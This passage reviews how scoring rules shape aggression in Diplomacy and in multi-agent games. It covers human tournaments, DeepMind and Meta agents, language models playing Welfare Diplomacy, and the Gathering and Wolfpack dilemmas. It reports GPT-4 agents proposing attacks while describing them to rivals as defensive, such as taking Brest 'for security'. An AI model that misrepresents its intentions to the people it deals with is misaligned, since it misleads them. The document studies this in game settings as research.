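The conditional agent kept most of the benefits of cooperation and gave its partner a reason to cooperate too. The same happened in a version of Pong in which a player who scored gained 1 point and the opponent lost 2. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained new selfish agents in Coins against fixed partners. Agents trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it, while those trained against the conditional agent learned to cooperate.

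Judging the partner by the value of its actions mattered a great deal. A stricter strategy, which switched permanently to selfish play after any unexpected move, did no better than a selfish agent because it mistook harmless differences in style for defection. The successful method requires knowledge of the partner's rewards and a way to simulate the game, and Lerer and Peysakhovich tested it only with two players. It also retains an aggressive policy for retaliation, which in Coins means taking the other player's coins. An agent that had learned only from shared reward would never have learned to do this.

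## Winning, drawing and ranking: how Diplomacy is scored

The weights on other players' results in the previous section stay the same throughout a game. In most board games, nearly all the points depend instead on a few events, such as a win or an elimination. Players of Diplomacy, a game of alliances among seven rivals, have used many rules for scoring a draw, and the choice of rule affects which rivals a player benefits from attacking and when.

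### The game

The board is a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. Each of the seven players leads one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) summarises the rules. Each power starts with three or four centres and one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre. A power that captures centres can build more units, one that loses centres has to disband units, and one with no centres left is out. A player who controls 18 centres, a majority, wins outright, which players call a solo. The remaining players can also end the game on any turn if they all agree to a draw.

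Each turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, support another unit or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across water. All units are equally strong, so an attacker needs support to dislodge a defender. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) gives an example in which France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy, Germany orders its army in Munich to the same province, and both moves fail. If a French unit in Marseilles supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont, the support no longer counts and both moves fail again, so Germany needs Italy's help to keep France out.

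Players can support anyone's units, and a power with three or four units rarely gets far without help from others. Players therefore need allies to reach 18 centres, but only one player can win, so an alliance has to end for either partner to succeed. Because orders are secret, an ally can attack without warning. Experienced players often combine against whoever comes close to 18, so draws are common. Most AI research uses the "no-press" version, in which players can't send messages and have to infer one another's intentions from their moves.

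Under the scoring rules that researchers use, the seven players' scores always add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum. Two players can still both gain at the expense of the other five, which gives them a reason to negotiate that they wouldn't have in a two-player zero-sum game. So the fact that the game is zero-sum reveals little about how hostile any two players should be to each other.

### Two ways to score a draw

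Draw-size scoring divides a drawn game equally among the survivors, however many centres each holds. The blog series *Tournament Scoring* (2020) explains that each of n survivors gets 1/n. The rulebook supports this equal split. A player quotes it in *Moderate scoring systems*, a forum thread on the website webDiplomacy, as giving everyone with pieces left on the board an equal share in a draw.

Sum-of-squares scoring gives player i

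Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²),

where Cᵢ is the number of centres that player i controls. Squaring favours large powers, because a power with twice as many centres as another gets four times the score. Under both rules, a solo earns 1 and everyone else gets 0.

On the same forum, teccles (2020), in *Scoring systems*, proposed a simpler rule that gives each player its share of the centres, without squaring. The table shows how all three rules score two attacks, assuming that the game ends in a draw straight afterwards:

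| | Draw-size | Share of centres | Sum-of-squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From 12/12/10 to 13/12/9** | | | |
| Attacker (12 → 13) | 0.333 → 0.333 | 0.353 → 0.382 | 0.371 → 0.429 |
| Bystander (12) | 0.333 → 0.333 | 0.353 → 0.353 | 0.371 → 0.365 |
| Victim (10 → 9) | 0.333 → 0.333 | 0.294 → 0.265 | 0.258 → 0.206 |
| **From 14/12/6/2 to 16/12/6** | | | |
| Attacker (14 → 16) | 0.250 → 0.333 | 0.412 → 0.471 | 0.516 → 0.587 |
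| Largest bystander (12) | 0.250 → 0.333 | 0.353 → 0.353 | 0.379 → 0.330 |
| Victim (2 → 0) | 0.250 → 0 | 0.059 → 0 | 0.011 → 0 |

In the first attack, a power with 12 centres takes one from a power with 10, while a third power stays at 12. Sum-of-squares scoring divides the square of a power's centre count by the total of all the powers' squares, so the attacker's score rises from 144/388 (37%) to 169/394 (43%). Under draw-size scoring, nobody's score changes. In the second attack, the leader eliminates the smallest power, which raises the leader's score under every rule.

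The rules also give bystanders different incentives. Under draw-size scoring, the 12-centre power gains as much from the elimination as the leader does, without moving a unit. It has no reason to protect the victim, though it might prefer that another power do the fighting. Under sum-of-squares, the same elimination lowers its score by about 0.05. In general, when a power with *a* centres takes one from a power with *b* centres, the sum of the squares changes by 2(*a* − *b* + 1). Bystanders therefore lose if the victim was no larger than the attacker, and gain if the victim was at least two centres larger. Sum-of-squares thus gives them a reason to defend small powers against large ones.

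The scoring rule also changes which power is the best target. If the leader in the 14/12/6/2 position instead takes one centre from the 12-centre power, its sum-of-squares score rises to 225/386 = 0.583, almost as high as if it had taken two centres to eliminate the smallest power. Under draw-size scoring, only the elimination raises the leader's score, by 0.083.

Captures also matter under draw-size scoring while the game continues, because more centres mean more units, which help a power survive or win outright. The immediate scores best describe players' incentives near the end, when an outright win has become unlikely.

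### The debate among players

Brandon Fogel, a tournament player who helped to design another scoring system, compared the rules in Diplomacy World (2020). He considered the roughly 79,000 logically possible ways one power can take a centre from another. Under draw-size scoring, only 16% of these captures raise the attacker's score. Under sum-of-squares, 93% are worth more than one point out of 100. Many of the positions would presumably never occur in a real game, and Fogel points out that his measures only cover the immediate change in score. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that sum-of-squares almost always gives a small reward for attacking, while draw-size scoring rarely gives a reward but gives a large one when it does.

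The same article measures how much each system rewards survival. Sum-of-squares scores 0.26, while Dixie, a variant of draw-size scoring that also gives some points to eliminated players, scores 11.90. Similarly, a player in *Moderate scoring systems* complains that under sum-of-squares, powers with one or two centres have almost no reason to fight for survival, while strong powers fight over centres of no strategic value. In another thread, *How often do games draw?*, a player prefers draw-size scoring because systems that count centres give crippled powers almost nothing, and online players who expect nothing tend to abandon the game. *Tournament Scoring*, part of a blog series, defends sum-of-squares. It concedes that the system exaggerates small gaps between powers, but its author finds the clear results satisfying and thinks dull games are less likely.

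Under draw-size scoring, games can drag on just so that the survivors can eliminate one more player. Some tournaments therefore let players surrender, accepting exclusion from the draw while they still hold centres. Fogel explains that players do this when they could not withstand a coordinated attack and cannot credibly threaten to hand someone a solo. Surrenders shorten the game, but a count of attacks would understate how aggressive such a game was, because the weak player lost its share of the draw to a threat nobody had to carry out.

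The incentive to eliminate other players before a draw depends on the survivors dividing a fixed total. Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* notes that a smaller draw might not matter in a single game but counts as a stronger result when players compare results across several games. A contributor to *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring* argues that sharing a draw equally encourages elimination only if players treat draws as zero-sum. If each survivor received 0.25 regardless of how many there were, three survivors would gain nothing by eliminating a fourth. The game would then be general-sum, like Welfare Diplomacy, a variant that scores welfare instead of conquest.

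Other tournaments score by rank. Under one such system, Carnage, points depend almost entirely on finishing order. Suppose a game ends with the powers holding 17, 11, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 centres. Carnage gives the leader 25 points out of 100 and the two-centre power 17.8. Sum-of-squares gives them 69 and 1, and draw-size scoring gives each of them 14.3. Under Carnage, the leader could lose five centres and keep almost all of its score, as long as it stayed first. As in Shubik's games of status, attacks raise a power's score when they change the order. Fogel finds that 34% of possible captures under Carnage are worth less than 0.01 points, but 66% are worth more than one point, because powers are often only one centre apart.

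Some evidence suggests that human players adapt to these differences. Under Tribute, which Fogel helped design, each survivor gives points to the leader for every centre the leader holds above six, so coming second is worth little more than coming fourth. In the first round of one Tribute tournament, five of seven games ended with two or more players tied for the lead, and games lasted about two game years longer than in events under other systems. An online league that used both Tribute and sum-of-squares in one season also had more ties under Tribute. Fogel thinks this happens because a junior partner gets so little from an alliance that allies insist on finishing level. However, many of the tournament's players said that they only needed to reach the top seven and did not want to become targets in the second round, which would favour ties under other systems too. Players were also not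 assigned to scoring systems at random, and the number of games is small.

### Why trailing players gamble

David Maletsky, in the same issue of Diplomacy World, insists that a solo is the only goal of the game and that scoring systems exist only to break ties. Suppose a tournament took this literally and gave 1 point for a solo and 0 for any other result. A player who expected a draw would then have nothing to lose by trying any plan with some chance of a solo, even if it usually led to their own elimination or another player's solo.

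The other rules make gambling costly to different players. Take the 14/12/6/2 position again and suppose that a player can either accept a draw or try for a solo, scoring 0 if the attempt fails. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds the player's score from the draw:

| Centres held | Winner-take-all | Draw-size | Sum-of-squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | any chance | above 25% | above 51.6% |
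| 12 | any chance | above 25% | above 37.9% |
| 6 | any chance | above 25% | above 9.5% |
| 2 | any chance | above 25% | above 1.1% |

Sum-of-squares makes the leader cautious but leaves the small powers almost as reckless as winner-take-all does. A two-centre power cannot realistically reach 18 centres, but the same reasoning applies to any desperate move, such as abandoning a defensive line to try to grab a few centres. Under draw-size scoring, the smallest power has as much to protect as the largest. A rule that reduces the leader's aggression can thus make trailing players more aggressive.

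*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) analyses similar incentives in firms that pay workers according to who produces more. Output in the model depends on effort and luck, and effort is worthwhile if the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by the gap between the prizes, exceeds its cost. If the winner gets 100 and the loser 60, effort that raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points is worth 0.05 × 40 = 2. Doubling the gap to 80 makes it worth 4. When luck matters more, the same effort raises the chance of winning by less, so a firm needs a wider gap to motivate its workers.

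Workers in that model could only improve their own output. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) also lets them damage their colleagues' output. Sabotage that raises a worker's chance of winning by 5 percentage points is worth as much to that worker as honest effort with the same effect, so a wider pay gap encourages both. Firms may therefore do better with more equal pay, particularly if their workers have many opportunities to harm one another.

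Football provided a test in 1995, when its governing body, FIFA, raised the reward for a league win from two points to three and kept a draw at one, to encourage attacking play. A team that is level late in a match and opens up the game gives up one point for a chance of winning. Under the old rule, this was worthwhile if the team would win more than half the time. Under the new rule, it only has to win more than a third of the time. But a team that is already ahead now loses two points if it concedes an equaliser, where it used to lose one, so a foul that breaks up a promising attack became more valuable.

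Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, compared matches in the Spanish league before and after the change. They used cup matches, whose knockout format the change did not affect, as a control in case refereeing had become stricter in the meantime. After the change, league teams tried to score more often, but they also committed more fouls and received more yellow cards. Teams that took the lead became more defensive, and goals did not increase. Moschini (2010), in *Incentives and Outcomes in a Strategic Setting*, examined leagues in 35 countries over three decades and found more goals and fewer draws under the new rule. This contradicts the Spanish result on goals, but not the one on fouls. Fouls are closer to aggression as defined here than most measures from competitive games, since they directly obstruct an opponent. The Spanish study supports the prediction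 that a bigger prize for winning increases attacks on rivals, at least among people who already know how to carry out such attacks.

### The scores behind the Diplomacy agents

AI researchers also had to choose a draw rule, and several of them trained their agents on one rule and judged them on another. Anthony and colleagues, at DeepMind, first trained their agents to imitate human games. They then improved them through best response policy iteration, in which an agent repeatedly samples possible orders, picks those that do best against earlier policies and trains on the resulting games. During training, games had a 5% chance of ending each game year after the first two, and each power received its share of the controlled centres as its reward, or 1 for a solo. The evaluation used draw-size scoring, in which each of n survivors scored 1/n after about 80 game years. Extra centres at a draw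 therefore raised an agent's score in training but not in the evaluation.

Each evaluation game put one agent of one kind against six of another, so the single agent would be expected to score 1/7, or 14.3%, if all were equally strong. Single agents from the three main versions of the method scored between 20% and 30% against six copies of DipNet, an earlier agent that imitated human players. These results show that the agents were strong, but not whether the training reward made them fight over more centres than the evaluation justified.

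SearchBot, by Gray and colleagues at Facebook, has a similar mismatch between the scoring rule it was built for and the one it mostly played under. It imitates human players and improves on their moves by looking one turn ahead, using a network that estimates final sum-of-squares scores. When it played anonymously on webDiplomacy, most of the human hosts chose draw-size scoring. In 116 games it won 16 solos, drew 43 and lost 57, for an average score of 26.6%. Gray and colleagues calculated that the same games would have earned it 30.9% under sum-of-squares, so its play suited that rule better. Part of the difference may come from its opponents, who had little reason to contest centres that didn't affect their own scores.

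Later agents mostly used sum-of-squares throughout. This applies to the agent in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) and to DORA and Diplodocus, both discussed below. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, fine-tuned a language model on moves and value estimates from a search algorithm, and judged it by sum-of-squares and by its rate of outright wins. Their comparison included Cicero, an agent that Meta had developed for the full game with negotiation, here playing without messages or search. In a mixed population of agents, the results were:

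| | Sum-of-squares score | Outright wins | Survived without winning | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% | 22.3% | 50.3% | 27.4% |
| Cicero | 20.8% | 20.5% | 50.1% | 29.4% |
| DORA | 5.7% | 4.7% | 33.0% | 62.3% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that DipLLM's higher win rate and lower elimination rate indicate a more aggressive and effective approach than Cicero's. The figures support "effective". An agent can win more often by attacking more, but also by choosing better targets or defending better, and the study did not count attacks. (Language models that receive their goals only through a prompt are a separate case, which a later section covers.)

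The worked positions show what each rule rewards, and the tournament results suggest that people respond to those rewards. The draw rule's effect on AI agents' aggression is still a prediction, because no study has trained the same Diplomacy agent under both draw-size and sum-of-squares scoring and compared how it attacks.

### One score, several ways to play

Such an experiment would need more than one training run per rule, as the results for DORA show. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained DORA entirely through self-play, without human games or extra rewards for captures. On each turn, DORA proposes candidate orders for every power, estimates how the resulting positions would turn out and calculates an approximate equilibrium among the candidates. It then plays that equilibrium and trains its networks on the result. Draws were scored by sum-of-squares.

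In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, its results depended on the other players. A single SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs, while a single DORA scored 11.0% against six SearchBots. Both scores are below the 14.3% expected if the agents were equally strong.

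SearchBot learned from human games, and DORA had developed different habits. When two powers attack a third together, one has to move and the other has to support that exact move, so both must expect the same roles and the same target. Either arrangement is an equilibrium, but a player who follows one among players who follow the other will keep supporting moves that nobody makes. The two-player game has no allies to coordinate with, which would explain why DORA did so well there.

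Differences also arise without human data. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA twice, from different random starting points. One agent from one run scored 7.5% against six from the other, and 3.2% when the runs were swapped. The two runs used the same rules, reward and learning method but produced agents that could not work together. Another agent, which began with networks trained on human games, scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but 3.2% against six DORAs.

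These scores measure compatibility, so they cannot be used to compare how many attacks different runs produced. Some conventions probably involve more attacks, or different victims, than others. A researcher who trained one agent under each draw rule could therefore mistake a chance difference in conventions for an effect of the scoring. Several training runs per rule would help to separate the two, as would tests against unfamiliar opponents.

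For Diplodocus, the researchers dealt with the problem by changing the agent's objective. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, had it maximise

expected score − λ × distance from human play,

where the distance measures how much the agent's probabilities for its possible orders differ from those of a model trained on human games. With a large λ the agent copies people, and with a small λ it mostly pursues its score. Diplodocus assumes a range of values for the other players but uses a low one for itself, so that it anticipates human habits and responds to them with stronger play.

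Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Each game had one AI agent and six people. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. Their objective combined the score with a penalty for departing from human play. If human players habitually attack certain neighbours or hesitate to betray an ally, Diplodocus therefore has a reason to do the same, even where the scoring rule would favour something else.

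## Diplomacy scored by welfare instead of conquest

In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) kept Diplomacy's board, units and secret orders but replaced its zero-sum score with one that all seven powers can raise together. They had language models play both versions and counted the centres the powers took from one another. This study comes closest to directly testing whether a scoring rule changes how aggressively AI agents play the game.

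### Points for centres without armies

In Welfare Diplomacy, each power receives points every winter equal to the number of supply centres it controls minus the number of its units. The rules let players disband units freely in winter, so they can give up military strength for points. Points accumulate, and a power can never lose them. The game ends after a fixed number of years, however many centres anyone holds, and it has no winner because each player aims only to maximise their own total.

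Suppose a power with five centres and five units has three years left. Its points depend on what it does with its army and on what its neighbours do:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps five units and captures nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps five units and captures a centre each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Keeps two units for defence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Disbands everything, then loses two centres a year | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
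| Disbands everything and is left in peace | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Each unit subtracts one point every winter, and each captured centre adds one point every remaining winter. If this power captures one centre a year, it scores less than half of what it would by disarming among peaceful neighbours. Even if it disarmed and lost four centres, it would score more than if it stayed fully armed and lost none.

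Capturing a centre still moves points from one player to another, so players can only raise their combined score by keeping fewer units. The map's 34 centres yield 34 points a year if nobody has any units, and none if there is a unit for every centre.

Having no winner matters as much as the scoring formula. If a tournament ranked players by their welfare points, each would again benefit from a rival's loss, just as agents do when their reward gives negative weight to other players' results. The instructions therefore stressed that the models should maximise their own points and not try to have the most. Even so, GPT-4, playing Austria in one game, reasoned that it had to stay competitive with France, which was ahead.

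### When disarmament is stable

Disarming makes sense only if the neighbours don't exploit it. Mukobi and colleagues proved that players can disarm safely on a simplified board with six or more players. Each player starts with one unit in a home centre, which borders a single neutral centre, and all the neutral centres border one another. In the first year, everyone moves into the neutral centre next to their home, which gives each player two centres and one unit. The units then stay where they are until the winter of year k, when all players disband them. If anyone breaks this plan, the others seize that player's centres in retaliation.

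Each player earns 1 point a year before disarmament and 2 points a year from then on. In a game of T years, that makes

(k − 1) + 2(T − k + 1) = 2T − k + 1.

In a ten-year game, everyone gets 20 points if they all disarm in the first winter and 11 if they all wait until the last. Each year of delay lowers every player's score by one point.

The plan is an equilibrium for every k except T − 2. A player who disarms before the others gains a point that winter, but two neighbours can then occupy its empty centres. A player who stays armed while the others disarm can capture undefended centres, but its victims rebuild the following winter and take back enough centres to make the attack unprofitable.

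When k = T − 2, they run out of time. Suppose that the players in a ten-year game agree to disarm in year 8:

| | Year 8 | Year 9 | Year 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the plan | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Stays armed and attacks | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

In year 8, the attacker keeps its unit and builds a second, so it scores 2 − 2 = 0. In year 9, it captures two undefended centres, disbands one unit and scores 4 − 1 = 3. The others can't rebuild until that winter, and in year 10 they may be unable to stop it from holding four centres. It then disbands its last unit and scores 4. In an eleventh year, the others would take all its centres, and it would end up a point behind.

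Disarming in year 9 is safe because an attacker has only one year to profit. The attacker scores 0 and then at most 4, which is no better than scoring 2 and then 2. If everyone disarmed before year 8, a player could still rearm in year 8, but its new unit would start from home and could not reach another player's home centre within a year. The profitable attack requires a unit already in the middle of the board when the others disband theirs.

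The theorem shows that peace can be stable under this score, but it doesn't rule out more violent equilibria. Mukobi and colleagues only conjecture that the full game has similar peaceful equilibria. They also point out that players may lose points by punishing an attacker, in which case they might prefer not to carry out the threat that deters attacks.

Players can still dispute territory. On a second board, two players border the same neutral centre. If they disarm immediately in a ten-year game, whoever gets the centre can earn 20 points and the other earns 10. Either arrangement is stable, but each player prefers to have the centre, and if both keep trying to move in, neither gets it. Mukobi and colleagues expect disputes of this kind in the Balkans, where Austria, Italy, Russia and Turkey can all reach neutral centres.

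### What the language models did

The experiments used six models from 2023 or earlier: GPT-4, a base version of GPT-4 without the usual training as an assistant, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2. In the main experiments, seven copies of one model played each game. Each copy received the rules, the position and its messages as text, reasoned in private, and then wrote orders and new messages. Unless an experiment required otherwise, games lasted ten in-game years with three rounds of messages per turn, and each condition had five games.

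Mukobi and colleagues ran games of several lengths under each scoring rule and counted "stolen" centres, which one player had captured from another. In games of the same length, players stole centres at a much higher rate in standard Diplomacy. GPT-4 was about equally good at writing valid orders and occupying centres in both versions, so the lower rate under welfare scoring was not simply due to confusion about the new rules.

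The transcripts of GPT-4's games show a similar contrast. In all five welfare games the researchers examined, its agents occupied neutral centres, soon began to disband units and never rearmed. They rarely tried to enter another player's territory and did not consider attacks in their private reasoning. In standard games, GPT-4 often tried to move into occupied provinces and proposed joint attacks on third parties. It consistently described such moves as defensive. Playing Germany, for example, it told France that it was about to take Brest, a French home centre, for security. However, these standard games were much less violent than typical games between people.

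The researchers also measured how well the group did, using Nash welfare. They divided each power's points by the number of years, multiplied the seven results and took the seventh root. If six powers average 5 points a year and one averages 4, which is the best possible result on the standard map, the measure is about 4.8. If any power has no points, the measure is zero, however many points the others have. So a low value doesn't necessarily indicate aggression, since a power that never leaves its borders and never disbands a unit also earns no points.

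GPT-4 had the highest Nash welfare. Claude 2.0 also did better than players who chose their orders at random, but many of the other agents did not. Llama 2 captured no additional centres and alternated between disbanding and rebuilding its army. Models tended to achieve higher welfare when they could exchange more messages, and did badly in games without messages. Offering points for disarmament was evidently not enough, because a model also had to plan and coordinate well to earn them.

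### One attacker among disarmed neighbours

In another set of games, Mukobi and colleagues replaced one or two of the players with exploiters. An exploiter first played like GPT-4. Once the other players had ten or fewer units between them, or after three years, it switched to an agent that DeepMind had trained to play standard Diplomacy. When an exploiter held more than ten centres or only two years remained, it switched back to GPT-4, disarmed and collected its points. (The researchers had first tried to get language models to exploit the others by prompting, which worked much less well.)

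A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. Two exploiters together conquered more of the map but had to share it, so the less successful of the pair gained less than a lone exploiter did. These estimates are rough because each exploiter or pair played only one game. The reported figure for single exploiters is also the best result among five powers, so it probably overstates the typical gain. When all seven players were exploiters, Nash welfare was lower than when all seven played as GPT-4.

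Under welfare scoring, whether aggression raises a power's score depends on how its neighbours respond. Suppose a disarmed power has five centres and six winters to go. Staying disarmed earns it 6 × 5 = 30 points. If it builds three units in the first winter, captures two undefended centres in each of the next three years and then disbands, it earns 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 11 + 11 = 42. If its neighbours can defend themselves and it captures nothing, the same plan earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 5 + 5 = 18.

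GPT-4 hardly responded. In one game, Germany took an English home centre and built three new units. France, which had one unit left, hoped that Germany would keep its commitment to peace and did not consider rearming. Austria admitted that Germany's behaviour was worrying but still disbanded its last unit. In another game, Turkey lost every centre to Russia and concluded that it had maximised its points through peaceful alliances, including one with Russia.

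Mukobi and colleagues conclude that their agents lack the ability to punish defectors, which cooperation requires. Their theorem supports this, since the peaceful equilibrium depends on retaliation. But agents with this ability would not necessarily look more peaceful, because a power that rearms and takes an attacker's centres also adds to the count of stolen centres, even if its readiness to do so prevents larger attacks.

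### How much of the peace came from the score?

The exploiter games complicate the main comparison. GPT-4 kept disarming even when this was plainly losing it points, so its behaviour cannot have been a careful response to the scoring rule. It also never considered attacking neighbours who had disarmed, although the exploiters' success shows that this would have earned it points. Something besides the scoring rule contributed to the peace, and the instructions are an obvious candidate.

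The models playing Welfare Diplomacy read a detailed explanation of the score. They read that points measured how much a power had invested in its citizens' welfare, and that a power with strong peaceful alliances might do well to disband some of its forces. They also read that they would need some military power to enforce agreements and defend themselves. The prompt for the standard game left out this passage. It included the model's role as an expert playing Diplomacy and when the game would end, but not what counted as success. The comparison was therefore between an explicit goal in friendly language and no stated goal, and models in the standard game had to rely on what they already knew about Diplomacy, a game famous for betrayal.

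One of the researchers' tests could have separated the effect of the scoring from the effect of the wording. It kept the prompt's arithmetic but renamed the points "Oppression Points" and described them as investment in oppressing and controlling citizens. This was one of eleven changes they tried on Claude Instant 1.2, the model with the lowest Nash welfare. Some of the changes raised its welfare, though never to the level of random play, and others led to more conflict or more invalid output. The researchers tried only some of the changes on GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and these lowered welfare or made no difference. None of the tests used the standard game, so they can't show how much of the gap between the two versions was due to wording.

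The welfare games also differ from standard Diplomacy in letting powers choose to disband units. In the standard game, a power keeps its army as long as it keeps its centres, so the board stays full of units that can only fight or stand guard. In the welfare games there were soon fewer units that could attack anyone. The rules of play and the score together produced this effect. A cleaner experiment would allow disbanding in both versions and describe both goals in equally neutral terms. It would also need more than five games per condition, since each game has seven copies of the same model and one model's tendencies can determine the whole result.

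Together, the changes made these models steal fewer centres, but we don't know how much of the effect came from the score alone. Diplomacy players whom the researchers consulted expected skilled humans to play less peacefully. They thought it extremely unlikely that all seven powers would agree on peace early and keep to it, and predicted that players would first expand as usual, disarm later and still betray one another towards the end. None of them had played the new version, but their forecast is closer to the exploiters' strategy than to GPT-4's.

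### Later uses of the game

Researchers have since used Welfare Diplomacy mainly to study other questions. *DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes it as one of six strategy games that test language models' planning, social reasoning and teamwork.

Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, used this version of Diplomacy to study how translation errors affect negotiations. Copies of a newer model, Gemma 4, played all seven powers in four-year games, with five games per setup. Nash welfare was higher when the players could exchange meaningful messages than when they exchanged random ones or none. In some games, the powers formed two language groups, and a weaker model translated between them. In 46 messages, the translation turned "disarmament" into its opposite. Games with more of these errors also had more conflicts (provinces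 contested by several units), but the correlation was modest (0.34) and does not establish that the errors caused the conflicts. Average welfare hardly varied with the number of these errors. Every game used the same scoring rule, so these results don't show how scoring affects play.

Other recent studies keep conquest as the goal. Duffy, Paech and colleagues, in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets any language model play standard Diplomacy, including negotiation. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a seven-player variant set in ancient China, in which copies of Claude Opus 4.6 win by holding 14 of 27 centres or by having the most after 20 rounds. None of these studies repeats the comparison between standard and welfare scoring.

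Repeating the experiment with current models could produce a different result, because they may be less trusting than GPT-4. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reason at length first. Welfare Diplomacy gives players far more opportunity to retaliate, since they exchange messages and play for ten game years, so this finding doesn't predict war there. But it suggests that newer models would be more likely to notice an undefended neighbour. They might also be better at defending themselves, and under the theorem the outcome depends on both.

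### Diminishing returns on territory

Mukobi and colleagues also considered a simpler way to discourage conquest. The game would again last a fixed number of years, but each player's score would be a concave function of its final number of centres, such as the square root, so each additional centre would be worth less than the one before.

A power with four centres would score 2. Gaining a fifth would add 0.24, while losing one would subtract 0.27. If the power would gain one centre by winning a battle and lose one by losing, it should fight only if its chance of winning is above 53%, compared with 50% if every centre counted equally. The deterrent is stronger when more is at stake, so risking all four centres to gain another four is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 71%. For a small power, sum-of-squares scoring has the opposite tendency, because each additional centre is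 worth more than the last.

Square-root scoring discourages risky attacks but not safe ones. If a power with nine centres safely takes a neighbour's only centre, its score rises by 0.16 and the neighbour's falls from 1 to 0. The total score falls, but a selfish attacker still gains. A score that stopped rising at five centres would remove this incentive for powers that already had five. However, 34 centres cannot provide five for each of seven powers, so at least one would have fewer than five and could still gain by taking more.

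Mukobi and colleagues expected that players under a sufficiently concave score would occupy the neutral centres and then leave their units in place, at least until near the end. They preferred welfare points because staying put requires little cooperation, whereas players who disarm have to agree on a schedule and deter cheating. That is a good reason to use welfare points for testing cooperative skill. The concave score may be better for a designer who mainly wants less fighting, because keeping armies doesn't lower a player's score and nobody has to trust a neighbour enough to disband them. But players could still use those armies to attack in the last year, when the victims could no longer respond. The researchers did not test the concave score, so its effect on language models is still a prediction.

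## Aggression that earns no points

Under most Diplomacy scoring rules, players can often raise their scores by attacking and capturing territory. Agents also learn to attack in games that award no points for it. The best-known example is Gathering, the apple-collecting game by Leibo and colleagues.

### Gathering

Two agents move around a small grid map and score 1 point for every apple they pick up. Each apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. The agents can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent that takes two hits drops out of the game for a while. A hit doesn't change either agent's points.

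Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long agents stayed out after being tagged (hit twice). In each setting, they trained two independent Q-learning agents for 40 million steps and measured how often they attacked. Agents became highly aggressive where apples grew back slowly or time-outs were long, and less aggressive where apples were plentiful or time-outs were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When the attack rate changed with further training, it almost always rose. The researchers published the rates as a heat map without listing the values, so the direction of these effects is clearer than their size.

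"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" reports that agents attacked more when the time-out was longer. It calls the length of the time-out "conflict-cost", but the victim bears this cost. The attacker loses only the time it spends chasing and aiming. A longer time-out doesn't add to that, and it gives the attacker more time alone with the apples.

Suppose one apple grows every ten steps and two agents share the apples equally, so each collects 0.05 apples per step. If one agent spends ten steps landing two hits on the other and picks nothing during that time, it misses out on 0.5 apples. If the other agent is then timed out for 25 steps, the attacker collects 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 extra apples, for a net gain of 0.75. With a time-out of five steps, it collects only 0.25 extra, for a net loss of 0.25. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, the attacker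 collects nothing extra by being alone, however long the time-out.

Leibo and colleagues then built payoff tables by having cooperative and defecting agents play each other, with one table for each combination of apple regrowth time and time-out length. The cooperators were agents trained with plentiful apples and short time-outs, and the defectors were agents trained with scarce apples and long time-outs.

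Most of the tables that met the conditions for a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples. Fear arose because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had time alone with the apples. Two aggressive agents typically took turns knocking each other out, so each had some time alone with them.

### Wolfpack

In their second game, Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a third player, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within that radius. The idea is that two wolves can protect the carcass from scavengers better than one.

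In Wolfpack, the researchers varied the radius and the size of the reward for hunting together relative to the reward for hunting alone. Raising either one increased the average number of wolves present at a capture. Some agents cooperated by meeting up first and then hunting together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. The payoff tables for Wolfpack included prisoner's dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

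Defecting in Wolfpack means hunting alone, which harms nobody directly. The other wolf's presence raises the reward, whereas the other agent in Gathering only takes apples.

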